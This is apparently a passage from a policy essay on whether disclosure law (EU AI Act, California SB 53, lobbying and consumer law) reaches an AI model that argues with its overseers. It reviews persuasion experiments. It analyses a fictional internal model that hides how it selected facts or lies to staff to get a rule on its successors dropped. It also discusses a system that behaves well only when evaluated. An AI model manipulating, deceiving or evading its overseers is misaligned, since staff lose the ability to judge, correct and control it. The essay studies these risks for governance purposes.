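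A labelled chatbot that hides its aim can comply with both Articles, as long as it avoids the manipulation that Article 5 bans. In describing lawful persuasion, the Commission calls for an explanation of the system's objectives, but its transparency guidelines don't require one.

### Penalties and enforcement

Companies that breach Article 50 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and for EU institutions it is €750,000. For a large company, the maximum fine is less than half the maximum for a prohibited practice under Article 5.

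As with the ban on manipulation, national authorities do most of the enforcement. Under the amended law in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Commission's AI Office is exclusively responsible, with some exceptions, for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to the Commission's FAQ page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Office also covers systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those used by EU institutions.

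Providers have less help in complying with Article 50(1) than with some of the other duties. Companies that mark AI-generated content or label deep fakes can sign a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission has assessed as adequate, and use it to demonstrate compliance. The code doesn't cover the notices that Article 50(1) requires for interactive systems. The Commission says providers must decide for themselves what is adequate, taking the guidelines into account.

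The AI Office has opened a complaints procedure. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that a complaint must name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged infringement in detail. The Office may forward the complaint to a national authority, and complaints about systems outside its remit go directly to national authorities. The Office's formal requests for information in August did not concern Article 50.

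An investigator can easily prove that a well-known chatbot lacks a label by opening it. An agent that writes to people as if it were human is harder to catch. Investigators also can't easily tell whether a notice worked. DLA Piper says the guidelines aim for calibrated trust in companion and high-stakes advisory settings, which takes more than formal compliance. An authority can check that a label appeared at the start of a conversation about someone's pension, but it would need other evidence to find out whether the label made that person more careful about the advice.

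## Do such notices change how far people are persuaded?

Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that people judge a message differently once they know more about where it comes from. Researchers have tested this by giving large groups of people the same message or chatbot and varying only the notice. So far, telling people that the speaker is an AI has usually made little difference to their beliefs, but telling them what the AI is trying to make them believe has made quite a lot of difference.

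A notice can affect how much people trust the source, how far their beliefs move, or what they decide, and it may affect one without the others. A shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label may trust a chatbot less and still buy the mattress it recommends. Most of the experiments measured belief, usually by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement before and after a message or conversation. The subjects were members of the public, mostly paid survey participants, and none supervised the system they were dealing with.

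### How persuasive current systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

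The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. The AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points. Coaching against the AI didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it down and made its messages as short as a debater's.

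Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

The fourth experiment measured a decision, which was how much of a £1 bonus participants would give to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more on average than the control group, while those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7p more. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered participants a new £1 some four and a half months later. The AI's effect on policy views also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again after five to ten months. But this decay matters little if people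 act the same day, as staff might when deciding whether to retrain a model.

The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, or ask them to guess, so these figures measure persuasion without a disclosure notice.

### Notices that the speaker is an AI

The most dramatic evidence that identity disclosure reduces persuasion predates the current generation of chatbots. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a human or a bot. (The publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, describes them as customers of a financial services company.) An undisclosed bot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. The journal version, *Machines vs. Humans*, reports that purchases fell by more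 than 79.7% when the bot identified itself before the conversation.

Later experiments on beliefs have mostly found nothing like this. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any effect was probably under two points in either direction. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate readers thought the message was.

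Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same in live conversation. In late July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, and another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both stating that they were talking to an AI. Support rose by 12.6 points without the notice and by 13.1 with it, and the study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points either way. The notice also made practically no difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulated they felt.

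One possible reason is that the label was redundant. In every group, 98 or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, whether or not they had seen a label. But redundancy can't explain what Gallegos and colleagues found, because only 31% of their unlabelled readers thought an AI had written the message. Their label gave many readers new information, and the message moved them just as far. A more likely explanation is that the message relied on evidence, and a good reason to pay student athletes doesn't get worse because a machine wrote it down. (Describing the AI as an expert may also have offset some distrust.)

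Two further experiments compared an honest AI label with a false suggestion that the speaker was human, with different results. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. A language model then argued against it over two rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the description of the speaker made no significant difference. About a fifth of the "expert" group suspected an AI, but the result held when the researchers excluded them.

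In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with 554 British and American participants, recruited for their negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Each treated participant debated a conspiracy theory with a model over three rounds. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 5.88 points more among those who believed they were talking to a person, such as a journalist. Participants considered the supposed human more neutral, which seemed to account for much of the difference.

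Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health, and that opinions of AI may have worsened since the earlier study. Their estimate may also be too high, because they excluded 87 people who doubted their partner was human, which could have left a more credulous group. The result still lends some support to laws against bots that pose as people. It is much less relevant to an overseer, who already knows the speaker is an AI.

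Earlier research was also mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label named an AI as the author. In another experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

Labels seem to work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labelling an AI-generated image reduced belief in the claim it implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph persuades partly because it seems to record something that happened, and the label removes that reason for believing it, but an argument about tax policy doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

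The sales calls probably turned out so differently because customers who learned that a machine was calling could hang up before the pitch began. Survey participants are paid to stay, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required theirs to complete at least two rounds of chat. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure reduced sales less when the bot disclosed its identity later, which fits this explanation. The reduction was also smaller among customers with experience of AI, so the same disclosure might reduce sales less now that chatbots are familiar. An overseer whose job is to read a model's argument is more like the survey participant than the customer.

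### Notices of intent and bias

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw the same AI label, but their card also warned that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the others. These participants also argued more with the chatbot in their heads, felt more manipulated and rated it about five points colder, but they were not significantly angrier. The notice therefore reduced both trust and persuasion, and it made people think worse of the campaign that was supposedly running the chatbot.

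This is the best evidence that intent disclosure can work, but the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The card also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that admission from the effect of the rest of the card. Cain and Banker (2020) made a related criticism of conflict-of-interest experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratory studies that make it unrealistically clear that the speaker is lying on purpose. A model that openly argues for changing a rule, as in version A of the fictional case, would have no concealment to admit, so its notice might have a weaker effect.

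The chatbot also had no information about which notice each person had seen, so it couldn't adapt. A model with evidence that its overseers had read a warning could change its approach, for instance by conceding a few weak points early to seem balanced.

A warning about bias has a similar but smaller effect. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to correct the misconception over three rounds. Some participants first read that the model's training data leaned towards sources on the other side of politics. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 after the strongest warning, which therefore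 reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. Warnings of a bias against the reader's own party weakened persuasion significantly more than a general statement that models can be biased, which suggests that readers need to know the direction of the bias.

The strongest warning led people to write more and argue harder. Afterward, they trusted AI chatbots slightly less and were less willing to use one again to challenge their opinions. The warning didn't make them more accurate. The chatbot was defending the consensus among academic economists, so the warning left people further from that consensus than they would have been without it.

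A fall in persuasion doesn't prove that people are judging better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far people moved, not whether they had good reason to move, so their notice may have prevented some justified persuasion. An intent notice would make staff safer from a manipulative model, but the main risk for overseers is that staff would also be slower to learn from an honest one. For example, if a model correctly identifies a harmful rule and declares that it wants the rule changed, the declaration could make staff discount a sound argument.

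### Sponsored recommendations

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured people's choices instead of their opinions. They randomly designated a fifth of the books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to receive. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to one of five AI models. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The detection score below is the share of the books a participant named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

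| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

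Random choice would have produced about 20%. The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score, but sponsored choices fell by only 5.7 points. That drop could easily be chance; given the margins of error, the true reduction could be anything from nothing to about 12 points. Instructing the chatbot to hide its promotion made it less persuasive, presumably because it had to promote the books more gently, but also made the promotion harder to spot. Only 14.6% of people who used that chatbot reported any bias, compared with 22.3% of those whose chatbot promoted books without labels or instructions to hide it.

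The researchers also let people swap their book for $1, and offered the swap again after explaining the experiment and identifying the sponsored books. In each of the three groups with a persuading chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points after the explanation. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. They already had the essential information, but they seem to have taken it in only after the explanation.

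A label had much less effect here than the intent notice had in the policy experiment. One reason may be that the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse on average than the others, and readers lost little by ignoring the label. The warning was also vaguer. It told people that the chatbot would promote some products, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card quoted the chatbot's instructions.

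### Effects on the adviser

Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that advisers with a conflict of interest could become more biased after disclosing it, because they felt they had given fair warning or because they exaggerated further to offset the scepticism they expected. People who knew about the conflict generally didn't discount the advice enough.

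The finding that advisers give more biased advice when they disclose a conflict of interest has held up fairly well, though not in every setting. Sah replicated it in 2019 by repeating the main study from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). As in the original, disclosure had little or no effect on how recipients used the advice. But in Sah's 2018 experiments, disclosure made advisers less biased in some contexts. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, examined advisers with reputations to protect. They warn that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

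People who trust advice less aren't always more willing to refuse it. In experiments from 2013, Sah and colleagues found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest could lower people's trust in the advice and still increase the pressure they felt to follow it.

The advisers in these studies were people, and a language model may have nothing like their feeling of having given fair warning. The strategic motive is easier to imagine in a machine. If a developer trained a model partly on whether staff accepted its proposals, and a notice made those staff more sceptical, training could reward the model for exaggerating more, whether or not it felt licensed to do so.

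### Repeated notices

The experiments on chatbots tested each notice within a single session. Someone who works with a model every day could see the same notice hundreds of times, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that intent disclosure may have less effect as users get used to it. Their experiment can't show how quickly that would happen.

Their results do show that a notice can fail even when people remember it. In the group that saw only the AI label, 97.8% remembered it correctly, but the chatbot persuaded that group as much as it persuaded people who saw no notice. In the group without a notice, 29.5% falsely remembered an AI label, which suggests that many people already expect one and hardly register whether it's there. An intent notice is more likely to stay informative if it includes what the system is arguing for in each conversation, because its content then changes.

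### Knowledge and familiarity

Overseers know more about AI than most survey participants and can take longer over a decision, but the experiments give only modest reason to think this would protect them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively more. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that people who said they knew the topic well responded differently to the bias warning. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, neither education nor experience with AI significantly changed the label's effect, although older readers were less persuaded by a message labelled AI-written than by one labelled human-written.

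Familiarity with a model could make overseers easier to persuade. Participants in these experiments did not know the system that was trying to persuade them, while staff may have worked with a model for months and found it reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from someone the recipient already knows can be unusually effective, and they raise the possibility that a misaligned AI system could sway the people auditing it. Their participants, however, debated public policy with a partner they had no reason to trust and had no decision to make about the AI itself.

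## Does existing law reach an AI that argues with its overseers?

Existing law mostly does not reach an AI that argues with its overseers. In the fictional case, a developer's internal model tries to persuade three staff members to drop a rule its successors would otherwise follow. The model states its aim in version A. In version B it hides how it selected its true statements, and in version C it also makes false statements or exploits a personal weakness. Of the laws described so far, only the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation might apply to any version, and probably only to version C when the rule protects people from serious harm. A European code of practice and a Californian statute, both from 2025, address AI models that deceive the people in charge of them, but neither would require anyone to tell the three staff members what the model was doing.

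### Bot law and consumer law

Almost none of the elements of California's bot law are met here. An internal tool isn't "online" as section 17940 of the *Business and Professions Code* defines the word. The staff aren't buying anything. They might well vote on the rule, but the prohibition in section 17941 concerns votes in an election. They also already know the model is artificial, and nobody intends to mislead them about that.

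AB 410, the failed bill to widen that law, wouldn't have helped. The text archived by AGORA kept the public-facing requirement, and the model in version C could have met all the new duties by admitting it was a bot and still made false statements about the rule.

Consumer law is closer in substance, because version B closely resembles the sponsored mattress article. But the developer isn't selling its staff anything, so there is no trader and no consumer. The law fits slightly better when the overseer works for a customer. If a model persuaded a customer's supervisor to renew the contract for it, there would at least be a commercial decision to examine under American deception law. The European directive still wouldn't apply, because it protects consumers, not companies.

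### The AI Act's notice duty

Article 50(1) can apply to a developer's in-house assistant. However, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require no notice for properly trained staff, and people whose job is to supervise a model plainly know that it's an AI. (Consumer law has no such exception. The Commission notes that a company may have to describe a chatbot subscription to a customer before the sale, even if the customer can see that it's an AI.)

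A notice would achieve little here anyway. The guidelines require an AI agent to name the person it acts for, so the staff would learn that the model acts for the developer, their own employer. That is formally true but unhelpful, because the developer never asked the model to get the rule removed, and in version B the notice might even reassure the staff. Residents learn a lot from a notice that names the Bypass Campaign, because the campaign's chatbot presumably pursues the campaign's goal. Overseers can't assume that a model's aim matches its developer's, since checking this is part of their job.

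### The ban on manipulation

Version A is lawful persuasion under Article 5 if the model's facts are accurate and the staff remain free to reject its argument. The staff know which outcome the model is arguing for and that the argument is meant to change their minds.

Version C clearly uses a forbidden kind of technique. False statements are deceptive, and an appeal designed around one person's fear of seeming callous resembles the European Commission's example of personalised manipulation. It doesn't matter that nobody at the developer intended this, or that most colleagues would have ignored the appeal. Version B is more debatable. An authority could call the hidden selection misdirection or misleading information, but it would have to read the ban quite broadly, and the ban is interpreted narrowly.

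In both B and C, the model may have materially distorted the staff's decision if they dropped a rule they would otherwise have kept. The remaining condition is significant harm, which depends largely on the rule. If the rule stops successors from giving opinions on eating meat, dropping it means some users will hear an opinion they dislike, which isn't significant harm. But if the rule requires successors to alert a human when a user talks about suicide, and the staff drop it because the model argues that it violates the user's privacy, someone could die.

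The Act counts harm to people the system did not manipulate, and the Commission tells authorities to consider indirect effects. But a user would come to harm only after the staff drop the rule and the developer trains a successor without it, tests the successor and releases it. The developer could hardly argue that these steps were beyond its control, because it takes them all itself. However, each step also gives the developer another chance to notice that the rule mattered, which makes the harm less likely.

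The harm condition is awkward for oversight. If the alert rule did more harm than good, removing it would cause no net harm, and the ban might not cover the falsehoods the model used to get it removed. Whether the model's methods were legal would then depend on whether it was right about the rule. The staff were trying to answer that same question, and the falsehoods made it harder for them to do so well.

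### When internal use counts

An authority would also have to show that the AI Act applies to the model, because the Act has two exclusions for research.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices say developers can test features that might involve manipulative techniques in this phase. This makes sense, because a developer can't find out whether a model manipulates people without sometimes letting it try.

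The Zurich researchers could have cited Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. One of the Commission's examples is research into how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli from an AI.

"Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose, so a system can be in service without being on sale. The Commission gives the example of a public authority that builds a scoring system in-house and uses it to predict benefit fraud. If an AI developer shows an experimental model some old rules, grades its comments and discards them, the developer is only testing the model. Once staff rely on the model's comments to decide the real rules, as they do in the fictional case, the developer has probably begun using the model for itself.

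The developer could argue that Article 2(8) exempts the advice because writing rules for a successor is development work on a model that isn't yet in service. But a different model is giving the advice. If Article 2(8) exempted every tool a developer used to build its next product, it would also exempt emotion-recognition software pointed at the developer's engineers, even though the Act bans most uses of that software at work. The Commission doesn't discuss this situation, but the exemption seems to apply only to the model being developed.

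The developer has a better argument under Article 2(6) because it covers systems already in service. A model built and used only for AI safety research might qualify, but a general-purpose model that also drafts the company's contracts would not, because research wouldn't be its sole purpose. The developer's paperwork could affect the result, since the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An internal model may have very little such paperwork.

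The Act applies to a provider based outside the EU if the provider supplies the system in the EU or if somebody uses the system's output there. Neither condition is clearly met when a model in San Francisco writes a memo to staff in San Francisco. An authority could argue that the memo shaped a successor that Europeans later used, but Europeans receive the successor's output, not the memo.

Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. In the Commission's example, a city tests facial recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival. A developer that lets staff use a new model on real rules for a month, to see how well it works, may be doing something similar. The Act sets special conditions for such tests, including free and informed consent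 from participants. But staff who had agreed to a trial still wouldn't know what the model was arguing for, or how it had selected its facts.

### A system that behaves well only under evaluation

One example in the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 of the AI Act is a system that deceives its evaluators. It learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour during the evaluation and resumes it afterwards. The Commission considers this particularly dangerous because it "defies any external human oversight", and says the Act may prohibit such a system if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

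The example shows that deceiving overseers can count as a deceptive technique. It also supports the long causal chain in the suicide-alert case, since the system deceives the evaluators but other people may suffer the harm later. And it limits what the research exclusions protect. They cover an evaluation before release, but the ban can apply once the developer releases the system or puts it into service internally, because the developer is then supplying or using a system that deploys deceptive techniques.

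The Commission's reasoning fits version C fairly well, because staff can't oversee a model properly if they believe its false statements about the rules. It fits version B less well, because the example concerns a system that conceals its behaviour, while the model in version B argues openly and conceals only how it chose its facts. Both versions would still have to meet the harm condition.

### Human oversight under Article 14

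Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

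Article 14 contains no duty to disclose persuasion, though it would be a natural place for one. It treats over-reliance mainly as a human failing, like that of a driver who stops watching the road because the car usually steers well. In version B, the staff rely too much on the model's account because the model has hidden how it put the account together. A reminder to be careful wouldn't tell them which facts were missing.

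A lawyer could argue that the requirement about interpreting output obliges a provider to give overseers some way to discover the model's aim. If a model selected its facts to get a rule removed, staff who don't know this will misinterpret its memo as a balanced survey. The argument rests on a reasonable reading of Article 14's purpose, but a provider could answer that the requirement concerns technical matters, such as what a risk score means.

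The model in the fictional case probably isn't high-risk anyway. National Law Review's list of high-risk uses for stand-alone systems includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Advising a developer on the rules for its next model isn't one of these uses, even if much depends on the advice.

These duties also have not started to apply. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk obligations, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027. Systems covered by the EU's product legislation have until 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

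### The European code of practice

Leading developers must look for manipulation by their models as part of a wider duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are roughly large-scale ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one voluntary way to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers that sign the code must always assess four risks. Two of these, harmful manipulation and loss of control, bear on oversight.

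Under the code, harmful manipulation includes strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of "high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The code emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. This fits the three staff members' situation better than anything in the laws above. Their decision affects everyone who will use the successor, and in versions B and C they can't easily see how the model is influencing them.

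The definition may not cover the fictional case, because the code refers to risks from "enabling" such distortion. That word suggests a person using a model to manipulate somebody else, such as a lobbyist targeting a minister, and in the fictional case nobody is using the model against the staff.

The code's definition of loss of control covers that situation more clearly. It concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and resistance to goal modification among the possible causes. A model that misleads its developer about the rules for its successors could contribute to such a loss, particularly if it did so repeatedly, though one altered rule about eating meat would not.

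The code also applies earlier than the ban on manipulation. Samwald and colleagues expect developers to manage these risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Developers run lighter evaluations at chosen points and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. In that assessment, they must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators. A developer that has signed the code therefore has some responsibilities during the phase that Article 2(8) excludes from the Act.

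But a developer could fulfil these responsibilities, which are to assess and reduce risk, without telling the three staff members anything about a particular conversation. The code's security measures don't fill this gap. They treat models, like people, as possible insider threats, and call for background checks, isolated computing environments and checks for tampering with training data. The measure listed against social engineering (tricking staff into helping an attacker) is email filtering. None of this would do much about a persuasive memo that the staff had requested. The code also calls for training staff to recognise insider threats, and a developer could extend that training to cover arguments from its models.

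### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53*, enacted on 29 September 2025, comes closest to recognising the problem. It requires companies that train the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One such incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

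Two conditions narrow the provision on deception. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

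- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a serious crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Version A involves no deception, and version C does. Version B is uncertain because the statute doesn't define "deceptive techniques". In B or C, the developer might argue that the model subverted nothing, since staff considered a proposal and made a decision, which is how the company's process is meant to work. That argument is weak for version C, because a review is a control only if the reviewers can judge the proposal, and the model's false statements interfered with that.

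The threshold for catastrophe excludes far more. Losing the suicide-alert rule could lead to many deaths, but probably one at a time, and the law counts deaths and injuries from a single incident. Even a developer that discovered the whole deception might therefore not have to report it. A rule that successors must accept being shut down would be a stronger candidate for reporting, because the law lists evading control.

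SB 53 also covers internal use directly, so it doesn't raise the AI Act's question about when a system is "in service". A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

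A deceived developer could, however, pass on false information in these documents without breaking the law. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a model convinced staff that it was safe, and they repeated this in a report, the developer's defence would depend on whether it was reasonable to believe the model. That defence would be much stronger if the developer had checked the claim in other ways than if it had relied on the model alone.

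The table applies each instrument to the fictional case, assuming that the developer and its model are of the kind the instrument covers.

| Law or code | What decides the matter | Version A | Version B | Version C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's bot law | No public-facing site, sale, election or mistake about identity | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Consumer law | No trader and no consumer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
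| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Trained staff obviously know it is an AI | No notice needed | No notice needed | No notice needed |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Significant harm, and whether a research exclusion applies | Lawful | Probably lawful | Banned if significant harm is reasonably likely |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies only to high-risk uses, from December 2027 at the earliest | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
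| Code of practice | Developer must assess the general risk | No disclosure to staff | No disclosure to staff | No disclosure to staff |
| SB 53 | Deception must subvert controls and increase catastrophic risk | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable only in extreme cases |

### A developer's duty to its own staff

Disclosure laws usually require a duty holder to inform an outsider. The Bypass Campaign knows what its chatbot is for and the residents don't, so a law can make the campaign tell them. In the fictional case, the developer would owe the duty to its own staff. The AI Act doesn't treat those employees as separate deployers when they act under the company's control, and when they decide on the rules, they do so for the company.

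Employers can owe legal duties to their staff. Safety laws make them put guards on dangerous machines, and the AI Act protects employees from emotion recognition by their employer. But an employer that leaves off a guard or monitors its workers' moods usually hopes to gain at their expense. The developer in version C gains nothing from the deception, because it wanted its staff to judge the rule well. Fining the developer would punish the organisation that the model had deceived.

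Such a fine could still be useful because it would give the developer another reason to test its models for manipulation before letting them advise on rules. Users of the successor would suffer most of the harm from a bad rule, so the developer might otherwise spend too little on preventing that harm. Product-safety law can similarly hold a manufacturer responsible for a defect it never wanted.

The developer's ignorance is harder to overcome. A mattress company knows it paid for an article, and the dating company JDI knew it had created its Virtual Cupids. The developer in version B doesn't know how its model chose the facts, so it has nothing to disclose. At best, a penalty makes it investigate. A duty that begins only on discovery could even discourage investigation, because a company that never looks for deception will have less to report. SB 53 weakens that incentive a little by also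 requiring large developers to report on their assessments of internal risks.

Outside auditors and regulators could restore some of the separation of interests that disclosure law normally assumes. When a model argues with an independent auditor, the developer would benefit from a favourable verdict, so it has a reason to tolerate a model that argues too persuasively. The auditor has no such reason, and can complain to an authority without accusing their own employer.

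The code of practice relies on this separation. Samwald and colleagues generally require independent external evaluators as well as internal ones. Developers must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Without the evaluators' permission, a developer may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's replies, which makes it harder to prepare the model for their questions. But a developer may proceed without external evaluators if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

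Having auditors therefore answers part of the objection. If a developer let its model mislead an auditor and profited from the result, a fine would make as much sense as it does for a dishonest advertiser. But the auditor and the developer may both not know the model's aim, and separating their interests doesn't fix that. Auditors are also absent most of the time. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, whereas staff may take a model's advice on the rules for its successors all year.

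A regulator has even less contact with the model. The Office of Emergency Services can review reports of deception from developers and the public, but somebody has to notice the deception first. SB 53 also lets employees report concerns outside the company. In version C, this would help a fourth colleague who had read the model's written reasoning and recognised the false statements, but the other three, who believed the model, would have no reason to report anything.

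The law fits better when the overseers work for a customer. Suppose a bank buys an AI system from another company to assess loan applications, and the bank's employees supervise it. The system is on the market, and Article 14 will require the provider to equip those employees to oversee it. They could ask the provider to explain a suspicious pattern in the system's recommendations, and complain to an authority if it refused. But they have no say over how the provider trains the next version, which is what the model in the fictional case influenced.

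## What would a disclosure rule for such an AI have to say?

None of the laws above requires an AI system to tell its overseers what decision it is trying to get them to make. A few published proposals come close, but they are designed to protect the public rather than overseers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a notice of intent roughly halved a chatbot's persuasive effect. They suggest adding a system's persuasive intent and instructions to the identity label that Article 50 requires. They think such a notice should be binding and open to audit, because it depends on what the company behind the chatbot chooses to report.

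The FTC has proposed a policy against steering AI products away from the truth, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The agency reasons that consumers don't expect hidden ideological objectives to distort an AI system's output. It would apply the same legal test whether a company steers its product for profit, to shape public opinion or to comply with a state law. Rosenberg (2023) had earlier urged policymakers to protect people from "agenda-driven" conversational agents that adapt their influence in real time.

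These proposals mostly assume that somebody chose the AI's agenda. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their chatbot's instructions on a card because they had given them. In the fictional case, nobody told the model to get the rule removed, so the developer has no such instructions to quote.

### Rules for people who persuade officials

Some laws cover attempts to influence public officials, whose position is closer to an overseer's than a shopper's is. Under the U.S. Code's *Identification of clients and covered officials* (2023), part of the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist who is asked by an official during a conversation must name the client and say whether the lobbyist is registered and whether the client is foreign. In letters and emails, registered lobbyists have to volunteer this kind of information only about foreign interests.

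Lobbying law fits oversight better than consumer law does because it applies without a sale and assumes the official already knows that somebody wants something. But it discloses the client's name, which would tell an overseer nothing new, since the model's client is her own employer. The section also doesn't require lobbyists to say which outcome the client wants, presumably because they have to say so anyway to argue for it.

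The same section lets the lobbyist ask whether the other person is a covered official, and the official or their office must answer. A disclosure duty triggered by talking to an overseer raises the same problem, because a model often can't tell whether a user has authority over it. But telling the model would be risky, since a manipulative model would learn whom to target. The developer can more safely attach the notice using software outside the model, based on where the conversation takes place.

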